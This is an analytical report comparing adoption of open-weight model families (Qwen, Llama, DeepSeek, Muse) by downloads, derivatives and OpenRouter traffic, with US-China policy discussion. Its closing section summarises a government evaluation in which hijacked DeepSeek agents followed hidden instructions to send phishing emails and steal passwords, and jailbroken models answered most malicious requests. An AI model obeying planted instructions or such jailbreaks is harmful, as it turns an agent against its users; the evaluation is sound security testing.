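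DeepSeek accounts for very few new derivatives. Chinese models made up 70% of them in February 2026, and Qwen alone made up 69%. Even if the two figures come from slightly different samples, Qwen must have supplied nearly all of China's share. DeepSeek's main models are too big for most people to fine-tune.

DeepSeek does better in likes. Llama models dominated the list of most-liked models until DeepSeek-R1 took first place, with models from several countries below it. Hugging Face treats likes as a sign of attention more than use, and R1 had received a great deal of attention.

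### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter records how much text, measured in tokens, its customers send to and receive from each model, which is closer to actual use than downloads are. Llama also does worst on this measure. In Lambert and Brand's data, Meta's share of the tokens handled by open-weight models peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and was zero by August.

People were still using Llama in August. Its figure is zero because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data for only the ten most used open-weight models each month, and by then no Llama model was among them. The same limit can hide much of Qwen's traffic, because Qwen's users are spread over dozens of models while DeepSeek's are concentrated on a few.

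A fuller count comes from Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, a joint analysis by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They added up the tokens for every model from November 2024 to November 2025:

| Developer of open-weight models | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 |
| Qwen | 5.59 |
| Meta (Llama) | 3.96 |
| Mistral | 2.92 |
| OpenAI | 1.65 |

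Llama comes third, with 71% of Qwen's traffic. The annual totals include Llama's best month and several months before Qwen3's release, so Qwen's lead by the autumn of 2025 was presumably larger than in those totals.

DeepSeek processed 2.6 times as many tokens as Qwen. Its share of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's top-ten data peaked at 75.6% in June 2025 and was still 31.1% in January 2026. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, had the second-largest share that January, when its MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% within about a month of its release. Many of OpenRouter's customers evidently switch between models, which takes them very little effort.

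Aubakirova and colleagues describe OpenRouter's users as millions of developers and other people, with more than half of the usage coming from outside the United States. Programming is a major use, as is creative role-play, which accounts for more traffic than most people would expect. Customers don't need powerful hardware, so DeepSeek's 671B model is as easy to use through OpenRouter as a small Qwen, and small models lose their main advantage. The data also excludes anyone running Qwen3-4B on a laptop.

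Longpre and colleagues decided against relying on OpenRouter as a source. They thought its range of models and users was too narrow and its figures were skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere. OpenRouter may understate Llama's use, because Llama is easy to get elsewhere and a company that already rents it from a large cloud provider has little reason to send its requests through another service.

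OpenRouter's token counts include the reasoning that some models write before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 may produce thousands of tokens for a question that a Llama model answers in a hundred. Part of Meta's fall in early 2025 may reflect longer outputs from its competitors, although that couldn't have removed every Llama model from the top ten.

Among open-weight models, Chinese models as a group rose from 2.8% to 72.7% of the top-ten tokens in the fourteen months to January 2026. Closed models, however, processed about 70% of all tokens on OpenRouter over the year that Aubakirova and colleagues studied. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% a week, slightly less than the 13.7% for open-weight models from the rest of the world. These averages give a quiet week in 2024 the same weight as a busy one in late 2025, so they understate how far Chinese models had moved ahead by the end of the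 period. Chinese open-weight models reached nearly 30% of all traffic in some weeks.

### Small and large models

These measures disagree largely because of model size. Qwen has 44% of the downloads of models below 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has 47% of those above 250 billion. Small models account for about three quarters of all downloads in the ATOM series, so small Qwen models alone make up roughly a third of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track.

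Their lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class show where Qwen's advantage over Llama comes from. These are lifetime counts from May 2026, added up by developer:

| Size class | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 185.9M | None listed | None listed |
| 1B to 5B | 681.4M | 163.0M | None listed |
| 7B to 9B | 291.6M | 267.9M | None listed |
| 10B to 50B | 111.0M | 33.4M | 24.7M |
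| 50B to 100B | 28.1M | 47.9M | 4.6M |
| 100B to 250B | 15.4M | None listed | None listed |
| Above 250B | 3.8M | 24.5M | 71.3M |

About nine tenths of Qwen's lead over Llama is in models with 5B parameters or fewer. That proportion hardly changes without Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a very popular model that Alibaba released after Qwen overtook Llama. The two families are almost level between 7B and 9B, and Llama is ahead in two of the larger classes. Llama's models have had longer to collect downloads, so a count of recent months would look better for Qwen. Still, these lists don't show that Qwen has overtaken Llama among models above 50B.

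Qwen appears to lack a significant lead in two size classes besides the largest, although Lambert and Brand write that the largest is the only one. In their own lists, Llama leads between 50B and 100B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 37.8 million downloads in the class from 100B to 250B, more than twice as many as the four listed Qwen models combined.

Qwen's lead is therefore greatest where automated tests inflate download counts most, but this doesn't mean the tests created the lead. Hugging Face maintains that the preference for small models is real, even allowing for the tests. It also notes that developers release far more small models than large ones, which raises small models' combined downloads. Among the most popular models, a typical one between 1B and 9B has only about four times as many downloads as one above 100B.

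### Which claims hold on every measure

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw downloads to 1 September 2025 (Lambert and Brand) | 325.4M | 323.7M | Well behind both |
| One download per user per day, models from August 2024 to August 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | 4.6% | Under 2.2% | 9.6% |
| New derivatives, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 69% | 11% | Very few |
| OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 5.59 trillion | 3.96 trillion | 14.37 trillion |

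Qwen is ahead of Llama in every row. The measures have different weaknesses, so a flaw in one is unlikely to appear in the others. For instance, test servers can't explain Qwen's lead on OpenRouter, and long reasoning can't explain its lead in derivatives. The figures from Longpre and colleagues are the least reliable because Llama 3.1 is missing from them. Still, the measures together make it very likely that developers as a whole had come to prefer Qwen to Llama by the end of 2025.

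The evidence that Qwen is the most used open-weight family is weaker. DeepSeek ranks first among the original developers on two of the four measures, the two that best exclude repeated automatic requests. Lambert and Brand write that all the available usage data are strongly correlated with downloads and show the same trends. That is true when comparing Qwen with Llama, but not with DeepSeek. It is safer to call Qwen the most downloaded family by the Hub's public counts, and the one that developers most often build on.

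China leads the United States in downloads, new derivatives and the recent OpenRouter data, but the size of the lead varies widely. It is very large in new derivatives, while the 1.3-point lead in the data from Longpre and colleagues could disappear with a different start date. Only the ATOM series shows when Qwen's total downloads passed Llama's, which was in September 2025. The other records cover whole years or monthly shares, so they can confirm that developers had turned from Llama to Qwen but not when Qwen's total moved ahead.

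All four measures also miss models that organisations run privately on their own machines. When a reader of Interconnects asked about American public bodies that can't or won't use Chinese models, Lambert replied that many of them were still on Llama. He expected them to fall behind as better models came out.

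## November 2025 to December 2026: the gap after the crossing

Qwen's lead over Llama in the ATOM series grew from 1.7 million downloads on 1 September 2025 to 466.1 million in March 2026. Lambert and Brand give these totals:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Total on 1 September 2025 | 325.4M | 323.7M |
| Total in March 2026 | 942.1M | 476.0M |
| Added in between | 616.7M | 152.3M |
| Average per month | 90M to 103M | 22M to 25M |

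Qwen added about four downloads for every one Llama added. The averages are ranges because the exact March date is unclear. A March label in this series normally means 1 March, but the same Qwen total also appears in a chart caption alongside figures for 27 March.

The gap widened because Qwen's average monthly downloads more than doubled. Llama had averaged at least 24 million downloads a month in the six months before Qwen passed it, and it stayed close to that rate afterwards, although Meta released no new Llama models. Llama remained comfortably in second place. DeepSeek, which passed Mistral to take third place in January 2026, had only 128.2 million downloads at that point.

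One small model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, contributed a surprising amount to Qwen's gain. Released in October 2025, it had 206.8 million downloads by May 2026, an average of nearly 30 million a month, which was more than the whole Llama family averaged. If the rate was steady, about 130 million of those downloads came before March. Without them, Qwen would have gained about three times as many downloads as Llama instead of four times as many.

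These are the last totals in Lambert and Brand's report. Later ones appear on the daily Interconnects' *Open Models Dashboard*.

### Monthly downloads against eight rivals

Lambert and Brand also set Qwen's monthly downloads against those of eight other developers combined:

| Month | Qwen | Eight rivals combined | Qwen's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 87.5M | 61.3M | 1.4 |
| February 2026 | 153.6M | 71.2M | 2.2 |

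The eight they name for December are Meta (Llama), OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot (Kimi). For February they mention only "the 8 other, leading open model builders", presumably the same companies.

If so, Meta and DeepSeek supplied more than half of the February total. Lambert and Brand give a separate figure of 32.8 million downloads that month for the other six companies (OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot), which leaves 38.4 million for Meta and DeepSeek. Six small Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B, had 32.9 million downloads in February, about as many as all of those six companies' models in the series combined.

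The December list omits Google, which had about 60 million downloads a month in 2026, nearly twice as many as Meta, according to Hugging Face's summer report. Adding 60 million to the rivals' total would put them ahead of Qwen in December, by 121 million to 87.5 million, but not in February. That overstates Google's weight, because Interconnects found that BERT and image-recognition models like SigLIP, which the ATOM series leaves out, dominate Google's downloads. Still, the claim that Qwen beat all its main rivals together is better supported for February than for December.

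### Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and Lambert and Brand warn that the launch may have exaggerated Qwen's lead that month. It can't have done so by much, because people and programs were mostly downloading older Qwen models. The most successful new model Lambert and Brand followed, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had 2.1 million downloads after two weeks. Ten models that successful would have accounted for 21 million of Qwen's 153.6 million downloads in February, and without those 21 million Qwen would still have had nearly twice as many as the eight rivals combined.

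Qwen3.5 was nevertheless a strong release for its age. To compare new models with old ones, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). It divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-most-downloaded model in its size class at the same age. A score above 1 means a model is on course for its class's top ten. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, while the tenth-place model in the 1B to 5B class had 500,000 at that age, giving Qwen3.5-4B a score of 4.8.

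| Model | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10.4 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 7.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 | Not given |

The small model has the lowest score after 30 days, mainly because the tenth-place mark is much higher for small models. About nine tenths of Qwen's lifetime lead over Llama comes from models of 5B or less, so the larger models did better against their own classes than Qwen's earlier record would suggest. Even the 397B model, which few people can run at home, reached ten times the tenth-place mark. Qwen did not lead every class, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b outscored the 122B model in the same class with a score of about 20.

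Qwen3.8 was the next generation to attract wide attention. According to the investor Tunguz, Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter version on 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot released the slightly larger Kimi K3. A preview doesn't put a model's parameters on the Hub, and Alibaba had kept some earlier models closed.

The Qwen3.8 model that became popular on the Hub was the far smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August. It received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise of any model in the site's history. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives nearly 19,000 likes after less than three months. Likes show attention more than use, but a quantised 27B model fits on a good gaming card, so many people can at least run it.

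The Qwen team lost staff during this period. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) links to the newspaper's 13 August report on a former Qwen engineer who had launched an AI start-up in Shanghai. Alibaba still released Qwen3.8-27B that month. A weaker team would be slow to affect download totals, because so many downloads go to models that are already a year or two old.

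### Hugging Face's summer count

Hugging Face published its own comparison on 14 August 2026, in a report on the first seven months of the year. The monthly averages below are the report's totals divided by seven. The number of Meta derivatives is calculated from the report's statement that Qwen had 2.6 times as many.

| Developer | Downloads in 2026 | Average per month | Derivative models |
|---|---|---|---|
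| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045M | 292M | 151,448 |
| Google | 418M | 60M | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227M | 32M | About 58,000 |

Qwen had nine times as many downloads as Meta. Since Meta's figures cover more than Llama, Qwen's lead over Llama alone must have been larger. Llama accounted for only a little over half of the derivatives of Meta's models, for instance.

Hugging Face's Qwen figure appears to conflict with the ATOM series. Lambert and Brand counted 942.1 million Qwen downloads from 2023 to March 2026, while Hugging Face counted more than twice as many in seven months.

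Growth explains part of the difference between the two sources. Only two or three of Hugging Face's seven months fall within Lambert and Brand's period, and Qwen's monthly downloads rose from 59.9 million in September 2025 to 153.6 million in February 2026. But growth is unlikely to explain all of it. If both sources had counted the same models, Qwen would have needed about 350 million downloads in each month from March to July, more than twice its February figure.

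The rest probably comes from which models are counted. Lambert and Brand leave out embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that search engines can compare texts, and image generators. Alibaba publishes both kinds under the Qwen name. Hugging Face's figure seems to include nearly everything on the Qwen account. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* counts every repository and gives 2,061 million, only 16 million more than Hugging Face.

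Outlier filtering can't be the reason, because Lambert and Brand had stopped using it by August 2025.

Small models outside the usual chatbot families can have very high download counts. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all historical downloads on the Hub, and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. The most extreme case is the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had 1.55 billion downloads in the seven months, about three quarters as many as the entire Qwen family, according to an automatically drafted summary of the summer report on news.baeke.info (2026). Headlines that called Qwen the world's most downloaded open AI model were right only about families of models, because no single Qwen model came close to that count.

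The derivative figures suggest steadier growth. Developers published 180 to 210 new models based on Qwen every day through the first seven months of 2026, according to a passage of the report that Constellation Research quotes. Hugging Face took this as evidence that people were choosing Qwen by habit, not only in response to new launches. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that repackages other developers' models for easier fine-tuning. Many of its uploads are versions of Qwen.

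### What Alibaba's 3 billion includes

In the same week, Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. News outlets disagreed about what the number covered:

| Outlet | Period | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| China Daily | All time, on all platforms | No named source |
| Fortune, from Bloomberg | The past six months | No named source |
| Global Times | The past six months | Hugging Face's report |

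*Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Global Times, wrongly credits the 3 billion figure to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own figure was 2.045 billion for a slightly longer period.

China Daily's reading fits the other evidence best. Qwen had 385.3 million downloads in the ATOM series at the start of October 2025 and gained 87.5 million in December. If October and November each fell between September's level and December's, the year-end total was about 590 to 650 million. Adding Hugging Face's 2,045 million gives roughly 2.6 to 2.7 billion on the Hub by the end of July 2026. The first half of August, the older Qwen models missing from the ATOM series, and downloads from Alibaba's ModelScope site could easily account for the remaining 300 or 400 million.

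For the six-month reading to be right, the other platforms would have needed many more downloads. At 292 million a month, Qwen had about 1.75 billion downloads on the Hub in six months, so ModelScope and the rest would have needed another 1.25 billion. This could be true, since Alibaba can see ModelScope's counts and outsiders mostly can't. But Alibaba's all-time total would then have been larger than 3 billion, and it would be strange to advertise the smaller number. Most likely, someone combined Alibaba's all-time figure with the period covered by Hugging Face's report.

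Fortune and the Global Times both compared Qwen's 3 billion downloads with Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million, which makes Qwen look 7 times as popular as Google and 13 times as popular as Meta. Unlike the 3 billion, Google's and Meta's figures cover only Hugging Face in 2026. Measured the same way, Qwen has 5 times as many downloads as Google and 9 times as many as Meta.

Alibaba's count of derivatives, more than 300,000, is also about twice Hugging Face's 151,448. Alibaba may have counted every model with a Qwen tag, as Hugging Face did for the higher of its two March figures, or added derivatives from ModelScope. The stricter count is better for comparing developers because Hugging Face also gives it for Google and Meta.

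### The autumn of 2026

Hugging Face's next report, published on 30 November 2026, put the number of Qwen derivatives above 170,000, at least 18,500 more than in the summer. At the earlier pace of 180 to 210 a day, developers would have needed about three months to publish that many, so interest in building on Qwen seems to have held steady into the autumn.

The latest monthly download figures come from a weaker source. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article that an AI model wrote for an automated news site, draws on Model Pulse, a daily record of the Hub's 30-day download counts. It reports that Qwen had 51% of downloads of the language models it tracked in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier, while Meta had 4.6%. Unlike the ATOM series, this count credits copies and fine-tuned versions to the developer of the original model.

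Those figures are at least consistent with Hugging Face's. Meta's 4.6% share was 40.8 million downloads, which implies about 890 million for all the language models and about 450 million for Qwen. The Stochastic Parrot reports that 38% of Qwen's downloads went to copies on other people's pages. Without those, Qwen had roughly 280 million downloads on Alibaba's own pages, close to the average of 292 million in the summer report. The two counts don't include exactly the same models, so a match this close is partly luck, but badly wrong figures would be unlikely to match this well.

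By this measure Qwen had about eleven times as many monthly downloads as Meta, a year after the two families' cumulative totals had been almost equal. Over that year, monthly downloads of all the tracked language models rose 2.8-fold, while Meta's fell 19% from 50.7 million. Most of Meta's loss of share therefore came from growth in downloads of other models.

### Meta's Muse models

Meta's newest models are called Muse. The first, Muse Spark, came out in April. Tunguz lists it among the year's open-source releases, but it was almost certainly closed, because in August Meta was still only promising to publish the parameters of a later version.

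Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026, a little over a year after Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it released. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta announced that it would concentrate on open-weight models and released one called Muse Glimmer. It also promised to release the parameters of Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model, within a few weeks.

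Zuckerberg explained the decision in an essay of more than 6,000 words that contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed. He also criticised American restrictions that benefit "foreign labs" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

Muse Glimmer avoids two of the problems that put developers off Llama 4. Muse-Glimmer-30B, the version in Hugging Face's autumn report, has an Apache licence instead of Meta's own licence. With 30 billion parameters, it is also small enough to fit on a good gaming graphics card when quantised, and it falls in the gap that Llama 3 left between 8B and 70B.

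Muse-Glimmer-30B had a modest 1.25 million downloads by the autumn report, about three and a half months after the August announcement. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size, had reached 2.1 million in two weeks. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, which was starting again under a new name, while Alibaba's users were already in the habit of upgrading from one Qwen to the next.

It is less clear whether Meta kept its promise about Muse Spark 1.2. 凤凰网科技's account of the autumn report names Muse-Glimmer-30B as Meta's contribution to that season's open-weight models but doesn't mention Muse Spark.

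Muse isn't a Llama model, so charts comparing Qwen with Llama leave it out, though Hugging Face's totals for Meta as a company may include it. This has made little difference so far, because Muse's 1.25 million downloads over several months are a small fraction of what Meta's models receive in a single month.

### Why people still download old Llama models

Nearly all of Llama's downloads in 2026 went to models that Meta had released in 2024 or earlier. This is normal on the Hub. According to news.baeke.info, none of the 25 most downloaded repositories in the summer report dated from 2026, and thirteen dated from 2022. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 most liked. People like a model in the weeks after its release but can keep downloading it for years.

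Existing software is one reason Llama models are still downloaded. A company that built a product on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 2024 has tested its instructions and safeguards with that model, and would have to test them again with another. As long as the product works, its servers may keep requesting the same files, even if better models are available. Researchers also keep old models to compare new results with earlier ones.

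Some people also still choose Llama for new work. Its share of new derivative models stayed at about 10% from May 2025 to March 2026. Lambert and Brand point out that this was well above most developers' share, even though Meta had released so little. Some of these models probably came from organisations that won't use Chinese models. For much of that time, those organisations had few other small American models with as much supporting software.

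Llama's decline has been slow. According to The Stochastic Parrot's figures, Meta's monthly downloads fell by about a fifth between September 2025 and September 2026. If they keep falling at that rate, they will take about three more years to halve.

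## What the shift meant for American and Chinese leadership

China passed the United States in total downloads shortly before Qwen passed Llama. Lambert and Brand give these regional totals for the ATOM series:

| Region | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97M | 1,150M | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177M | 723M | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65M | 163M | 2.5 times |

The United States lost the lead in downloads to China even though downloads of American models quadrupled that year, because downloads of Chinese models rose almost twelvefold.

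China overtook the United States in summer 2025, but the evidence does not support a more precise date. Lambert and Brand date the change to late July and put China's lead in August at 23 million downloads. If the August figure covers downloads up to 31 July, as their labels imply, China built that lead very quickly. It had been closing the gap by about 20 million downloads a month since March, and at that pace it would have needed to go ahead in late June to lead by 23 million on 31 July. At the pace of the following months, about 58 million a month, it would have needed to go ahead around 20 July. However, the ATOM Project's essay of 4 August put both countries at about 300 million downloads and described the change as still to come.

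### How much of China's total is Qwen

Qwen accounts for 942.1 million of China's 1.15 billion downloads, or 82%. All other Chinese models have about 208 million, mostly DeepSeek's. Llama accounts for 476 million of the American total, which leaves 247 million for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other American developers. Without Qwen and Llama, the United States would be slightly ahead.

In March 2026, China's lead over the United States (428 million downloads) was smaller than Qwen's lead over Llama (466 million). In this series, China's lead in open models reflects Alibaba overtaking Meta. The newer Chinese companies that attracted attention in 2025, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, looked "like a rounding error" in the adoption figures, according to Interconnects.

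### Each country's best models

China took the lead in quality about seven months before it did in downloads. On Chatbot Arena, the best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, in July 2024. DeepSeek V3 was the first to roughly match the stronger GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5.

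How far China led depends on the test. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduced the 4 December 2025 Arena ranking of open-weight models, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best American entry, came 24th, behind 22 models from five Chinese companies and one from Mistral. But the same table gives scores on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines ten evaluations. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scored 59, and only three of the other models listed scored higher, led by Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with 66.

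The Arena gap was also smaller than 24th place suggests. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 ranked first with a score of 1442, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1368. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 74-point difference means voters would prefer GLM-4.6 about 60% of the time. The OpenAI model was much smaller than some of its rivals, with 120 billion parameters compared with Kimi K2's one trillion.

Lambert and Brand think that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, since people choosing an open-weight model usually take the best one. This probably holds among models of the same size, but it doesn't explain the national totals, because the top-ranked models are too big for most people who download models. Z.ai and Moonshot held the top places on Arena but had few downloads compared with Alibaba.

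The same division appears in a timeline of key open-weight releases that Lambert showed to a Harvard class in October (*Open Language Models*, 2026). Nine of the ten releases it lists since the start of 2025 are Chinese, and the other is gpt-oss. Only one of the nine, the Qwen3 family, is from Qwen.

### What DeepSeek's R1 changed in China

Most Chinese companies were still building closed models when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) gives three reasons why many then began releasing open ones. DeepSeek had published its method for training a model to reason, so others could copy it. R1's MIT licence let companies put the model straight into their products. And R1 showed Chinese developers that they could get close to the best American models with limited computing power.

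Baidu, the search company, changed its approach the most. Its chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but the company went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each had eight to nine times as many releases as before. Tencent first put R1 into its consumer products, then began releasing its own models faster from May 2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Companies that had only used other companies' models, such as Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, started to train their own.

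Alibaba had published open-weight models since 2023 and released Qwen2.5 four months before R1, so it didn't need R1's example. R1 helped produce the many strong Chinese models in the Arena ranking, but it contributed much less to Qwen's 82% share of Chinese downloads.

The Chinese government has praised open-source technology in its AI plans since 2017 and paid for computing centres and the training of engineers, but Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, does not settle whether Chinese companies chose openness as a strategy or adopted it because American export controls had left them short of chips.

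### The ATOM Project's argument

The ATOM Project's August 2025 memo, *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, warns that the next important idea in AI could come from work on Chinese models, and that Chinese companies would be the first to profit from it. Its argument starts with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google published and companies everywhere built on. American companies now keep their best work secret while Chinese companies publish theirs, so academic researchers, who need models they can take apart, have turned to Qwen and DeepSeek.

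The ATOM Project blames neither closed companies nor Meta for this. It points out that closed companies devote most of their resources to the next model, whereas outside researchers can work on ideas that may take ten years to produce results. It compares Meta to a lone runner racing a team of five.

As a remedy, the memo proposes several American laboratories, each with at least 10,000 of the best AI processors, to train open models in every size, from those that run on a phone to the largest. Companies, charities and the government would share the cost. The memo warns against dividing the money among many small projects, because none could then afford to train a leading model. It calls for results within 6 to 12 months.

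In November 2025 the ATOM Project added a list of American developers. It counted roughly 20 laboratories releasing good open models in the United States, about as many as in China. Many of the American laboratories had less effect because they released smaller models under stricter licences. This suggests that the United States lacked ambitious releases, and that a few large investments might make up for it.

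The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that lost leadership leads to weaker research. An American university can download Qwen as easily as a Chinese one can. But it can't decide what Alibaba publishes next, and Alibaba has already withheld the base versions of its two strongest Qwen3 models, which researchers wanted. It also can't see the training data, although Meta didn't publish Llama's either. The argument therefore supports releasing models with their data, as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does with its Olmo series, more strongly than it supports building another Llama.

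### Reliance, standards and data

Meinhardt and colleagues, writing at Stanford in December 2025, focused more on who comes to depend on whom for AI. One of them, Christopher Manning, had signed the ATOM memo, but their brief is more cautious. Chinese models that are good enough, free to adapt and cheap to run let poorer countries use advanced AI without paying an American company for each request. This reduces American influence, even where the American model is better.

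That doesn't make the users independent. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, offers DeepSeek through its cloud service in South Africa and other African countries. A customer there may depend on a Chinese company for the computers, the software and the model, and Chinese authorities may be able to reach its data. Someone who runs the same model on a local machine has none of these problems. Download counts don't show how many users fall into each group, so Meinhardt and colleagues want governments to collect evidence on how organisations use the models before making policy. They also note that China's lead was only a year old and might not last.

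Luong argues that wide use could itself become a form of leadership. Users improve the models and build new applications, which attract more users, and in time the most widely used models set the technical standards. She describes a second feedback loop in Chinese industry, where factories and robots that run on cheap AI produce data that no one can collect from the internet, and developers use that data to train better models. Export controls on chips do little to slow this second loop.

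The first loop is weaker for open-weight models than for online services, because an American company that downloads Qwen and runs it privately sends Alibaba no data. Alibaba can learn from published derivatives and research papers, but so can Google and OpenAI. The industrial loop depends on factories in China using AI, and they would presumably do so whichever model family led the Hub's rankings abroad.

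### The sceptics' case

Lambert, who runs the ATOM Project, also makes much of the case against reading too much into downloads. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he says the long-term contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability. Companies need revenue to pay for the next round of investment, and many customers still pay for the most intelligent model they can get. An Interconnects survey of the field describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable work.

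Closed models processed about 70% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, and their share of spending must have been higher. Luong compares two models with equal scores on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026. GPT-5.2, a closed model, cost $4.81 per million tokens, while Kimi K2.5, an open one, cost $1.20. If those prices were typical, 70% of the tokens would account for about 90% of the spending. And OpenRouter doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions.

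Investment is just as lopsided. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025, according to estimates that Luong cites, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. (Another estimate put Chinese spending at up to $98 billion.)

Alibaba earns nothing when someone downloads Qwen, but it hopes that some users will later rent its cloud computers or buy services built on the model. Meinhardt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether this strategy will make money. The strategy suits Alibaba, the largest cloud company in China, better than DeepSeek or Z.ai, which have no cloud business. Many Western companies refuse to use Chinese models, even on their own machines.

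These objections are sound for revenue, but the ATOM Project's claim was about research, where a free model can matter more than a profitable one. The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether influence over researchers and small developers later turns into commercial or political power. The download record is far too short to settle that.

### What CAISI found about DeepSeek

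On 30 September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

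The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, also did similar work to DeepSeek for 35% less on average.

CAISI tested security in two ways. In the hijacking test, a model working as an agent, for example handling someone's email, came across hidden instructions from an attacker. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow them. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious programs and stole passwords. In the jailbreaking test, the user worded harmful requests to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model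 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The summary reports that DeepSeek did so four times as often as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The security results should worry a business that works in English more, because V3.1's English rate was about twice the American rate, and on questions chosen because they were politically sensitive.

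CAISI found that DeepSeek's downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. CryptoRank reports that CAISI found a 135% rise for Qwen. DeepSeek had started from a much lower base, however, and was still far behind Qwen in total downloads. Derivative models give a better idea of Qwen's position than these percentages do. CAISI's chart, which Meinhardt and colleagues reprint, shows that by September 2025 people had uploaded more derivatives of Alibaba's models than of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined.

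### How far the findings apply to Qwen

CAISI did not test any Qwen models in that evaluation, so its security figures don't apply to Qwen. Resistance to hijacking and jailbreaking depends largely on how a company trains a model after pretraining, which varies among Chinese companies. NIST later reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. Qwen could be more or less resistant than DeepSeek, and anyone planning to use it as an agent would need to test it.

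The findings on censorship carry over somewhat better, since every company that offers a model to the Chinese public must satisfy the same regulators. Willison noted that Qwen3 has built-in opinions about Taiwan's status. CAISI's later comparison of censorship, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, included one Qwen model, Qwen3-Next-80B. CAISI described DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, so the Qwen model must have been less censored. Language mattered a great deal in that test, as Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

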